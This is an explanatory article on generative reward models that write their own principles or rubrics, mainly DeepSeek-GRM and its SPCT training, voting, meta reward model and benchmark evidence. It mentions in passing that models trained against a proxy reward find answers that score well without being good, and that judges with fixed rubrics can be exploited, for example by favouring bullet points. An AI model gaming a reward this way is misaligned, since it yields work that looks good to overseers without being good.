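# Self-Generated Principles and Rubrics in Generative Reward Models

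## Reward models and the criteria they write

A generative reward model is a language model that assesses other language models' answers in writing. A program then extracts a score or a preference from the text. Developers use these models, also called "judges", to train chatbots and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Some judges first write down the standards that a good answer to the question should meet, then assess the answers. The best-known example is DeepSeek-GRM, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in 2025. Researchers disagree about whether these self-written standards contribute anything to the judging.

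Reward models exist because many goals cannot be written as a formula. A program can check the answer to a sum or run code against its tests, but it cannot check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT made famous, handles such cases by learning from people's choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and then improve the language model by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for people, who could not rate every answer, and a language model trained against a proxy for long enough tends to find answers that score well without being good.

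The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label that marks the better one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe how a conventional reward model learns from such pairs. It maps a prompt x and an answer y to a single number r(x, y), and a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns two of these numbers into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

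Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scored response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit the preference labels as closely as possible. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and the model outputs no explanation of either score.

### One number or written text

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced DeepSeek-GRM, distinguishes three designs. A scalar model returns only a number, a semi-scalar model returns a written assessment and a number, and a generative model returns only text, from which a program extracts the score. Because a language model can produce different text each time it runs, developers can run a generative model many times on the same answers and add up the scores,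 whereas a scalar model would return the same number every time. People can also read the text and dispute it.

Judges also differ in their output. A pointwise judge gives each answer its own score, which in DeepSeek-GRM is a whole number from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers without scoring them. Unlike pairwise choice, pointwise scoring works with a single answer as well as with several. A pointwise judge can still compare answers, and DeepSeek-GRM reads all the answers to a query together before scoring each one.

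An invented example shows the parts of such an output. Suppose that a user wants to know why the sky is blue, in terms that a ten-year-old would follow. Answer A is two plain sentences about air scattering blue light. Answer B is longer and livelier, and it explains that the sky reflects the sea. A judge might write this:

| Part | What the judge writes |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Correct explanation (weight 50%); words that a ten-year-old knows (30%); short enough to hold a child's attention (20%) |
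| Critique | Answer A rightly explains that air scatters blue light more than red, and keeps to simple words. Answer B is vivid, but the sky does not get its colour by reflecting the sea, and the text runs long. |
| Verdict | Answer A: 8. Answer B: 3. |

Criteria are the standards that a judge applies to an answer. The critique is its written analysis of the answers, and the verdict is the final score or preference. A rubric is an explicit list of criteria with weights, like the one in the table, though some rubrics consist of yes-or-no questions instead. The word comes from education, where teachers have long graded essays this way, according to the survey *The Rules of the Game* (Liu, Jin and colleagues). DeepSeek calls the criteria that its judge writes for each query "principles", but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reserves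 "principle" for a single dimension of quality, "rubric" for a set of criteria specific to one input, and "constitution" for a set that holds for every input.

The weights in the table need not determine the 8 and the 3. In DeepSeek-GRM, the program extracts the scores that the judge has written, and no calculation ties them to the weights. Other systems calculate the total from the weights. The standard formula in Shan and Shao's survey multiplies the score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the results, so changing the weights directly changes the total. This guarantees only that the total matches the individual scores, since a judge could still favour one answer and score it highly on every criterion.

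### From a fixed constitution to criteria for each query

Researchers used written criteria to steer judges before judges began writing their own. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote 16 principles by hand to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful output. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each comparison, they drew one principle at random and gave it to a language model as a multiple-choice question, with the two answers as options A and B. The model's probabilities for A and B became the label. They then trained a conventional preference model on 182,831 such comparisons, along with human labels for helpfulness. The same 16 principles applied to every prompt, and they affected the final score only through the labels.

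Bai and colleagues (2022) also let the labelling model reason in writing before it chose. The reasoning usually stated which option the model would choose, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. To get good training results, the researchers had to clamp the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

Reward models next began to use criteria written for each query. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) argued in *CARMO* that a fixed rubric invites exploitation. In their example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and gets a thin outline in bullet points, because bullet points correlated with thoroughness in the training data. CARMO prompts a strong language model to write criteria suited to the query, then scores the answer on each criterion and takes a weighted sum. One variant generates the criteria and scores in a single pass, and another does so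 in two steps. The model that writes the criteria may also receive a reference answer or, in comparisons, both of the answers being judged.

Gupta and colleagues support the design with two theorems. The first shows that for any finite, fixed list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality that no weighted sum of them can track. This is correct, but a standard built to defeat a given list may never occur in practice, and they present the result as an insight into how fixed rubrics fail, not as a refutation of them. The second shows that a scorer with only relevant criteria has a smaller error than one that uses some of its criteria on irrelevant features. It assumes that the generated criteria are the relevant ones, which a sceptic would want to see demonstrated. Gupta and colleagues also claim that once the criteria are explicit, the model attends only to those features. This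 may be true of some judges, but the theorems do not establish it, and most of the later dispute is about this claim.

DeepSeek's researchers trace their principles to Constitutional AI, whose criteria they describe as handicraft. They made the principles part of the judge's output and trained the judge to write them, using a method they call Self-Principled Critique Tuning. A single model reads the answers, then writes the criteria, the critique and the verdict in one run of text.

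### What the training reward looks at

In this kind of training, the judge is the model that learns, and a simple rule replaces the reward model. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek give the judge a set of answers in which the best one is already known. The judge's output earns +1 if it scores that answer above all the others, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one answer, the score must equal the label to earn +1. This verdict-only reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. The quality of the criteria doesn't affect it, so an output with empty criteria still earns +1 if its score is right.

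*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that uses these rewards to update the model. For each input, the model produces a group of outputs. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose a judge assesses the same preference pair four times and is right three times. The rewards are +1, +1, +1 and −1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. Each right output gets a value of about +0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. Training makes the three right outputs more probable and the wrong one less probable, with a stronger push on the wrong one. If all four were right, every value would be zero and the group would not push the model in any direction.

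GRPO in this form applies an output's value to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, so the criteria at the top get the same credit as the verdict at the bottom, however much they contributed to it. DeepSeek's mathematics team also tried having a second model reward each step separately, which worked better than a single reward at the end but requires a model that can tell good steps from bad ones.

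This kind of pressure can push a model to write strange text that happens to earn rewards. A KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty counters this. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from those of a reference copy, often the model before this training, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple of it from the model's reward. DeepSeekMath used a multiple of 0.04. The DeepSeek-GRM team raised it to keep the output in the right format and avoid severe biases, and gave no separate reward for format. Because the penalty covers the whole text, it also keeps the criteria close to what the judge would have written before this training.

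### What accuracy benchmarks measure

Researchers compare judges mostly by accuracy on preference pairs, which is the share of pairs where the judge scores the better answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. RewardBench (Lambert et al.) has 2,985 pairs in its four main sections, which cover ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning. People have verified which answer in each pair is better, often for a reason that anyone can check, such as a bug in one of two programs. Test sets from ordinary preference data are less reliable because human labellers disagree so often that accuracy on them tops out between 60% and 70%.

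*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) made the pairs harder to tell apart by superficial signs. Earlier benchmarks often took the good answer from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model. In RM-Bench, the same model writes both answers in most pairs, and the bad answer contains a subtle error. One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, which illustrates quantum superposition. A conventional reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence, 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. RM-Bench therefore presents each answer in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compares every style of the good answer with every style of the bad one. Its Hard score covers the pairs in which the bad answer has the more attractive style. Even leading reward models of 2024 reached only 46.6% on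 these pairs, which is worse than guessing. Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench.

These benchmarks are useful, since RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 both report that a reward model's score correlates strongly with the quality of the language models trained with it. But they record only which answer a judge prefers, so a judge that writes irrelevant criteria and then picks the labelled answer scores as well as one that carefully applies excellent criteria. A rise in accuracy when a judge starts to write criteria is also weak evidence that the criteria help, because the judge now writes more text before deciding, and the extra text might help whatever it contains. CARMO's reported gain of 2.1% on RewardBench could come from either the criteria or the extra text.

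### Three relations between criteria and verdict

A judge's criteria can relate to its verdict in three ways, which the blue-sky example can illustrate. The criteria may constrain the verdict, in which case answer B would have scored higher if the list had given most of the weight to vividness and none to correctness. They may have no effect, in which case the judge would have written 8 and 3 under any criteria or none. Or they may give the verdict away in advance. For example, a judge that has read both answers might write, as its main criterion, that a good explanation does not mention the sea. This criterion only restates an objection to B in general terms, so B has lost before the critique begins. This is leakage, in which the criteria contain the verdict or the correct label because their author knew the answers or the label. A leaked criterion can look very much like one that constrains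 the verdict, because the verdict agrees with it perfectly.

One judge could do all three on different queries, so researchers disagree about what usually happens. Gupta and colleagues, like DeepSeek's team, hold that criteria suited to the query improve verdicts. Sceptics reply that most self-written criteria change nothing, and that training a judge on its verdict alone does little to make it use them. A third view is that criteria help only when they come from a source other than the judge, as in "rubrics as rewards", where developers train a model on scores computed criterion by criterion from a rubric for each prompt.

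## How DeepSeek-GRM is trained to write principles

Liu and colleagues built the main version of DeepSeek-GRM, a family of judge models, from Google's open model Gemma-2-27B, and other versions from DeepSeek's own models with 16, 236 and 671 billion parameters. In a preliminary experiment, they had found that a model's verdicts barely improved when it used principles it wrote itself, but did improve when it used principles selected because they had led to correct verdicts. With Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), they tried to train a model to write useful principles unaided. SPCT starts with a prompt, then fine-tunes the model on sampled judgments, and ends with reinforcement learning.

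### The prompt and its standing criteria

The prompt describes the model as an expert scorer and gives it four criteria for every query. These are instruction adherence (how fully the answer does what the user asked), usefulness (accuracy and completeness), level of detail, and relevance (whether the answer keeps to the topic). Each criterion has four bands (9–10, 6–8, 3–5 and 1–2 points) with a short description and an example. For instance, an answer that gives one example where the user wanted three has "partially adhered" to its instructions and belongs in the 6–8 band.

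The model must then state further weighted criteria that suit the query, analyse the answers step by step, and give each answer an overall score from 1 to 10. The prompt includes an instruction to be as strict as possible. The output has one line each for the specific criteria, the analysis and the scores. The scores go inside a LaTeX box so that a program can find them.

DeepSeek-GRM therefore adds its principles to a fixed list, which Liu and colleagues included both as basic guidance and as examples of what a principle looks like. The prompt gives the fixed criteria no weights and has no rule for combining them with the new ones. In the blue-sky question, level of detail would favour the longer answer B, but the prompt doesn't specify how much that should count against the judge's own criterion of brevity, which has a weight of 20%. The judge has to decide this itself, and it need not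 explain how in its text.

Training examples that contain only one answer use a slightly different prompt. Its standing criteria are instruction adherence, clarity and accuracy, and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. All of these examples come from questions with checkable answers.

### One network writes the principles and the verdict

Let $x$ stand for the query, $Y$ for the set of $n$ answers, $P$ for the set of principles and $C$ for the critique, in which Liu and colleagues include the scores. When the principles come from outside, as in Constitutional AI, the judge only has to understand them. In SPCT the judge generates them as well:

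$$P \sim p_\theta(x, Y), \qquad C \sim r_\theta(x, Y, P)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples the text on the left from the probability distribution on the right. Both distributions have the subscript $\theta$, the model's parameters, so the same network writes the principles and applies them. A program then extracts the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ from $C$.

Moving the principles from the model's input to its output matters because reinforcement learning acts on the text a model produces, so it can improve the principles only if the model being trained writes them.

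Both formulas take the answers as input, so the principles can reflect whatever the model has noticed in the answers. This helps the criteria fit the case but also makes leakage possible. Since $r_\theta$ takes the answers as input along with the principles, a judge that ignored its principles would still satisfy the second formula. The formulas specify the order in which the judge writes the parts of its output, but not how much one part depends on another.

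### Fine-tuning on filtered judgments

The team started from the pretrained version of Gemma, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The first stage of training, which they call rejective fine-tuning, therefore mixes about 1.07 million ordinary instruction examples from DeepSeek's own collection with about 186,000 judgments, which make up about 15% of the total. Without the instruction data, the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on four benchmark scores fell from 68.8% to 63.3%.

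An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the training judgments. Liu and colleagues gave it queries and answers from internal and public preference data, including competition mathematics problems and UltraFeedback, a large collection of chat answers. They relabelled part of UltraFeedback because they found its labels poor. For each query, DeepSeek-V2.5 produced three outputs, each with principles, a critique and scores. The researchers discarded every output whose verdict disagreed with the label. If all three agreed with the label, they discarded the whole query because it was too easy to teach the model anything.

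This procedure yields no training example for a query that the model gets wrong all three times. For these queries, the researchers added "hinted sampling". They put the number of the best answer into the prompt, sampled one output and kept it if the verdict was right. On one dataset, HelpSteer2, the hint also gave the strength of the human labellers' preference. The model therefore already knew which answer was best when it wrote its principles, critique and scores.

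By the definition of leakage given earlier, the principles in these examples are leaked, because the model that wrote them knew the label. Liu and colleagues noticed that the hinted outputs sometimes take shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. They report a total of 186,000 judgments but not how many came from hints, so it is hard to know how much of its principle-writing the judge learned from a model working backwards from the label. The hinted examples did improve accuracy. The fine-tuned judge scored 68.8% with both kinds of example, 68.0% without the hinted ones, 67.4% without the unhinted ones, and 66.1% with neither.

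### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

The second stage uses GRPO with the verdict-only reward on about 237,000 examples from the same preference datasets. In symbols, with $j$ as the number of the answer that the label marks as best, the reward for an output is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_j > S_i \text{ for every } i \neq j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as a mistake. On the blue-sky question, scores of 8 and 3, 8 and 7, or 2 and 1 all earn +1, while 8 and 8 earn −1. The reward depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size or the gap between them.

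For each example the judge writes four outputs, a group size that Liu and colleagues chose as a compromise between cost and performance. With $\hat A$ for the value that GRPO gives an output by comparing it with its group, the algorithm maximises, for each token $t$ of that output,

$$\min\left[\rho_t \hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\right]$$

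Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the output. It starts at 1 and changes during training. The clip function holds it between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\hat A$ is positive, making the token more probable raises the objective only until $\rho_t$ reaches $1+\epsilon$. If $\hat A$ is negative, making it less probable raises the objective only until $\rho_t$ falls to $1-\epsilon$. This keeps a few lucky or unlucky samples from changing the judge too much in one update.

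The last term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Liu and colleagues tried 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 and found training most stable at 0.08, twice the value used in DeepSeekMath. When $\beta$ was too small, the judge collapsed on some parts of the benchmarks. If the reference copy $\pi_{ref}$ is the fine-tuned judge, as is usual, the penalty keeps the principles close to a style that came from DeepSeek-V2.5.

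The team also removed examples that a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, had judged correctly in all three attempts. This suits GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of responses that are all correct.

Both stages took fairly little compute. On 128 Nvidia A100 chips, fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter judge took 19.2 hours and reinforcement learning took 15.6, about 4,500 chip-hours in all. Even so, the larger versions, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM, got no reinforcement learning for lack of resources, and were fine-tuned on only 50,000 sampled judgments.

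### Voting and the meta reward model

In SPCT's voting procedure, the trained judge produces $k$ independent outputs on the same answers, each with its own principles, and the final score of answer $i$ is the sum of its scores:

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

The researchers shuffle the answers before each run so that any bias towards the first answer cancels out. Suppose three runs on the blue-sky question give answers A and B scores of 8 and 3, 7 and 7, and 6 and 7. The totals are 21 and 17, so A wins even though it tied in one run and lost in another. Voting also makes the scale finer, because 32 runs can produce any total from 32 to 320.

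Liu and colleagues' intuition is that repeated sampling should work because each principle is a point of view, and a larger collection should come closer to covering everything that bears on the answer. That may be true, but repeated sampling also averages out random errors and breaks ties, and it would do both even if the principles had no influence. Adding raw scores also gives more weight to runs with wide gaps. A run that scores two answers 10 and 1 changes the difference between their totals nine times as much as a run that scores them 8 and 7. Both runs earned the same training reward, so training didn't directly encourage the judge to save wide gaps for clear cases.

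Some runs are bad, and the team trained another model to discard them. This meta reward model, also built on Gemma-2-27B, is a conventional scalar model. It reads the query, the answers and one of the judge's outputs, and returns a number $m$ that is high if the output is likely to be right. Its training loss is binary cross-entropy,

$$L = -\left[c \log \sigma(m) + (1-c)\log\left(1-\sigma(m)\right)\right]$$

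where $\sigma$ squeezes $m$ into a probability between 0 and 1, and $c$ is 1 if the output's verdict agreed with the label and 0 if it did not. The training examples are the unhinted judgments from the first stage, including the wrong ones, along with fresh outputs from DeepSeek-GRM itself. In use, the meta model rates all $k$ outputs, and by default only the better half vote. In one published example it gave −15.8 to an output that had scored both answers 8, and 1.3 and 1.7 to two outputs that picked the labelled answer.

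Liu and colleagues describe the meta model as identifying whether the principles and critique are correct, but its training label depends only on whether the verdict was right. An output with careless principles is therefore a positive example if its verdict happens to be right, while a scoring error that leads to the wrong verdict makes an output a negative example even when its principles are good. The meta model also doesn't have to use the principles. Because its input includes the answers, it could compare them directly and approve the outputs whose verdicts match its own.

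### The benchmark results

The main figures are unweighted averages of four accuracies, one on RewardBench, two on PPE and one on RMB. PPE, a benchmark of reward models, has one accuracy for crowdsourced human preferences and one for questions with checkable answers. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and some of its questions require picking the best of several answers. "Greedy" means the judge always writes its most probable next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random, which voting requires. All figures are percentages.

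| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, one sampled output | 84.0 | 62.2 | 59.4 | 65.8 | 67.8 |
| Both stages, one sampled output | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuning only, greedy | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| Both stages, greedy | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Both stages, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
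| Both stages, 32 votes with the meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

DeepSeek-GRM needs both voting and the meta model to overtake GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, which had no special training as a judge. On the other hand it is almost certainly much smaller, and it improved a great deal on the model it came from. On a further test that asks whether a single answer contains a mistake, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B reached 65.8, DeepSeek-GRM 72.2, and DeepSeek-GRM with eight votes 74.4, just above GPT-4o's 74.3. (The measure there is the chance that a sound answer outscores a faulty one.)

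How much reinforcement learning helps depends on how the judge is run. With one sampled output, it raises average accuracy by 0.1 point, from 67.8 to 67.9, and the real gain may be smaller, since averaging the four reported accuracies gives 67.85 and 67.875. The small average change includes a gain of 1.2 points on RewardBench and a loss of 1.4 on RMB. The average gain is 1.1 points with greedy output and 1.3 with eight votes, from 69.3 to 70.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that SPCT makes a judge better at using extra computation. Reinforcement learning may have made the judge's errors differ more from run to run, so that they cancel in a vote, or it may have made the gaps between scores more informative. The averages don't show which explanation is right, and neither requires better principles.

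Reinforcement learning helped more when the team skipped the sampled judgments. Going straight from instruction data to reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%, close to what fine-tuning on the judgments achieved. The model seems to learn much the same thing from both stages, so whichever comes second adds less.

Voting also looks less effective against greedy output, the right baseline. Liu and colleagues report that 32 votes gain 3.1 points over a single sampled output, which scores 67.9. A greedy output already scores 69.9 with a thirty-second of the compute, so about two of those points only recover what random sampling lost. Voting gains 1.1 points over greedy output, and the meta model then adds a larger 1.8.

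The meta model may be partly judging the answers, not just the quality of the judgments. The more it determines the result, the more the whole system shares the strengths and weaknesses of a scalar model. The researchers trained a conventional scalar model on Gemma with the same preference data, and it scored 66.7% on PPE Correctness, well above the greedy DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8%, but only 57.9% on RMB against 69.0%. When the meta model picks a single output out of 32 without a vote, accuracy rises from 60.4% to 65.2% on PPE Correctness and falls from 69.7% to 65.2% on RMB. When the better half of the outputs vote, accuracy on PPE Correctness rises less, to 63.2%, but accuracy on RMB does not fall and reaches 70.3%.

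The team also trained a pairwise judge on Gemma, called "LLM-as-a-Judge", with the same two stages. It averaged 67.8%, against 69.9% for DeepSeek-GRM. Its prompt also asks for query-specific criteria with weights, but it names a winner instead of giving scores, and it had only paired answers to learn from in the second stage. The 2.1-point gap is therefore evidence for pointwise scoring rather than for self-written principles. The evidence on principles comes from a separate ablation, in which a version of DeepSeek-GRM without them reached 67.5%.

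Reinforcement learning lengthened the judge's outputs most on RewardBench's reasoning section, where greedy accuracy also rose most, from 79.2% to 83.8%. On ordinary chat, outputs barely grew and accuracy slipped from 94.7% to 94.1%. On the safety section, outputs became slightly shorter, but accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge learned to put more effort into cases that need reasoning and less into cases where good principles suffice. A simpler explanation for the reasoning section is that the judge learned to check answers at greater length. The judge is weak at checking answers. When the team added the correct solution to the prompt, accuracy on PPE Correctness jumped from 59.8% to 91.6%, so most of its failures there came from not knowing the right answer.

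The last headline claim is that running a judge more times can substitute for using a larger one. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5% with 32 votes, and the 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4% with a single greedy output. This result is useful for anyone who can run only the smaller model, but it is a weak comparison of methods because the larger model was trained without reinforcement learning and without most of the fine-tuning judgments.

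### Generative judges in DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek was already using a language model as a judge before SPCT. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek-V3 as a generative reward model that scored 87.0% on RewardBench, or 89.6% by majority vote over six outputs. DeepSeek used the model's judgments, with voting, as feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions. DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM and was not trained specifically for judging, scored higher on RewardBench than DeepSeek-GRM does without the meta model.

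The SPCT paper acknowledges that a generative judge is much slower than a scalar model of the same size, which hinders its use in large-scale reinforcement learning. One remedy it proposes is to write the principles ahead of time and store them, so that the judge, or a set of rules, would only have to produce the critiques.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's next major training run, describes a somewhat similar setup. Reasoning and agent tasks used rule-based rewards, while general tasks used a generative reward model "where each prompt has its own rubrics for evaluation". For helpfulness examples in which a search tool made a measurable difference, the team also developed detailed rubrics covering several dimensions of quality and had a generative reward model score answers against them. As worded, the rubrics belong to the prompt, and in the search example they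 exist before scoring, whereas in SPCT the judge writes new principles each time it reads a set of answers. Neither passage identifies who or what wrote the rubrics or mentions SPCT.

With *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company went further and stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Its researchers report that they curated "rubric-guided RL data" and used a generative reward model to evaluate the outputs. They also applied reinforcement learning to the judge, which is the model being trained, so it learns to answer and to assess at the same time. They claim that this makes the scoring highly robust and that a small, varied set of human annotations was enough. The paragraph describing this method contains no measurements to support either claim. It also omits who or what wrote the rubrics, what reward trained the model as a judge, and any comparison with a judge that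 had no rubric.

DeepSeek thus kept using generative judges and paired them with rubrics. It has not disclosed whether the judge still writes its own criteria, as DeepSeek-GRM does. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 alongside DeepSeek-V4 as models whose developers seem to build rubric-like criteria into training, and note that the developers often document these practices only in part.

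## The case that written criteria improve verdicts

The argument for self-written criteria is that they make a judge decide what matters before it scores anything. A letter of condolence can be good or bad in several ways at once, and a general-purpose judge that goes straight to a score hasn't decided which of them matter. It could instead begin by writing that warmth counts for half and length for very little. Because a language model generates each token based on the text before it, criteria at the top of the output can influence the critique and scores below. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes stating criteria before the judgment as a recent trend and cites DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, a judge from the University of Illinois, as examples.

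Reinforcement learning should then improve the criteria, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, put this part of the argument most clearly. They treat a rubric as an action that a model learns to choose, and posit that better rubrics lead directly to more accurate verdicts. Let $\pi(r)$ be the probability that the model writes rubric $r$, and $p(r)$ the probability that a judge using $r$ picks the labelled answer. Training on correct verdicts moves the rubric writer's parameters in the direction

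$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\,p(r)\,\nabla \log \pi(r)\,\right]$$

If $p(r)$ is the same for every rubric, the expression is zero, because the rubrics' probabilities must add up to 1 and one can rise only if another falls. If $p(r)$ differs, rubrics with a high $p(r)$ become more common. On the blue-sky question, suppose that a list with half its weight on correctness leads to the right verdict 90% of the time, and a list that favours vividness does so 50% of the time. With rewards of +1 and −1, their average rewards are 0.8 and 0. GRPO compares each output with its group, so over many samples it makes the first list more probable, even though the model was never told that correctness matters.

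Xu and colleagues alternate between training a rubric writer and a separate judge, and report that the whole system gains an average of 4.7% on reward-modelling benchmarks. DeepSeek-GRM relies on the same logic but uses one network for both roles. The logic is sound, but it needs $p(r)$ to vary with the contents of each list, a premise that DeepSeek's experiments bear on.

### Principles from another source

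Liu and colleagues ran their preliminary experiment on two sets of answer pairs. Chat Hard is the part of RewardBench with difficult chat questions, and IFEval is a part of PPE Correctness whose prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. GPT-4o wrote principles and then scores four times for each question, and the researchers kept the principles whose scores agreed with the label, calling them "filtered". They tested GPT-4o and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B with no principles, with principles each model wrote itself, and with the filtered ones. After training DeepSeek-GRM, they also gave its principles to GPT-4o and the filtered principles to DeepSeek-GRM. The figures are accuracies in percent.

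| Judge | Source of the principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-GRM | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | GPT-4o, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Its own | 78.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | GPT-4o, filtered | 77.0 | 58.5 |

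Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely help, which is true in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, Gemma gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard from its own principles. GPT-4o's 1.7-point gain from filtered principles on Chat Hard amounts to only about eight of the 456 pairs.

The filtering also used the test questions' labels. On the blue-sky question, a surviving list might put half its weight on correctness. But it might also contain the leaked criterion about the sea, or be irrelevant and survive because GPT-4o would have picked A anyway. The experiment therefore can't separate good principles from leaked ones.

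Any leak was weak. GPT-4o had already reached the right verdict with each of the filtered lists, yet it scored only 1.9 points higher on Chat Hard when given them again than with fresh lists. If a list determined the verdict, GPT-4o would have been right again on every question with a surviving list. Either its verdicts rarely changed from one list to the next, which would leave the filter few questions to improve, or lists that had accompanied a right verdict often failed to reproduce it. Neither possibility supports the claim that the lists determine the verdicts, though if the verdicts rarely changed, that may be because GPT-4o wrote much the same list each time.

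Gemma's gain from filtered principles is much larger, at 8.9 points on Chat Hard, or about 41 pairs. But unlike Gemma's own principles, these were written by a stronger model, GPT-4o, and filtered by the researchers. GPT-4o had both answers in its input, so its principles could pass its analysis of them on to Gemma. Testing Gemma with unfiltered GPT-4o principles would have shown how much of the gain came from the filter.

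The paper's best evidence that training produced better principles is that DeepSeek-GRM's principles also helped GPT-4o. They raised its accuracy to 78.1% and 58.3%, slightly above what the filtered principles achieved. Liu and colleagues contrast the two sets, so they presumably used DeepSeek-GRM's principles as written, without filtering them by the labels. GPT-4o shares no parameters with DeepSeek-GRM, so the benefit must have come through the text.

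With DeepSeek-GRM's principles, GPT-4o scored above its own baseline and just below DeepSeek-GRM on both sets (78.1 against 78.3, and 58.3 against 59.8). Good general standards would produce this pattern, but so would standards that hint at the answer DeepSeek-GRM preferred, since DeepSeek-GRM had also read both answers and judges these questions more accurately than GPT-4o.

DeepSeek-GRM scored 1.3 points lower on each set when it used the filtered principles instead of its own. This suggests that the principles affect its verdicts, since a judge that ignored them would score the same. The drop could also come from the unfamiliar setup, because DeepSeek-GRM was trained to write principles, not to receive them.

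### A judge without principles

Liu and colleagues call the principles "crucial" after comparing DeepSeek-GRM with a version that writes none. Without principles, the average score on four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5% with greedy output, and from 70.6% to 68.0% with eight votes. Accuracy fell on every benchmark, most on RewardBench, from 86.0% to 82.0%. The 2.4-point loss with greedy output is twice the 1.2-point loss they measured when they left the sampled judgments out of the fine-tuning stage.

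This is good evidence that generating principles is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that their content matters because, as with CARMO, some of the 2.4 points may come from the extra text, whatever it contains. The meaning of the loss also depends on how the team removed the principles. If it trained a new judge without them, the loss measures what they add to the whole method. If it told the finished judge to skip them, part of the loss could come from using a format the judge wasn't trained on. The tables list the variant only as "w/o Principle Generation", which doesn't specify how the principles were removed.

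In the ablation, using eight votes instead of greedy output improved the full judge by 0.7 points and the version without principles by 0.5, so most of the benefit of voting doesn't seem to depend on principles.

In one published example, the verdict goes against the judge's own weights. A user complains that an assistant's cryptocurrency prices are wrong. Answer 1 admits that it has no live data and explains how to find prices, while answer 2 supplies new figures. DeepSeek-GRM gave 30% of the weight to accurate prices and 15% to an updated table, and credited answer 2 with both. It credited answer 1 with guidance and clarity, which together carry 35%, and found that both answers met the remaining 20%. Taken at face value, these credits put answer 2 ahead by 65 to 55, but the judge gave answer 1 a 7 and answer 2 a 5.

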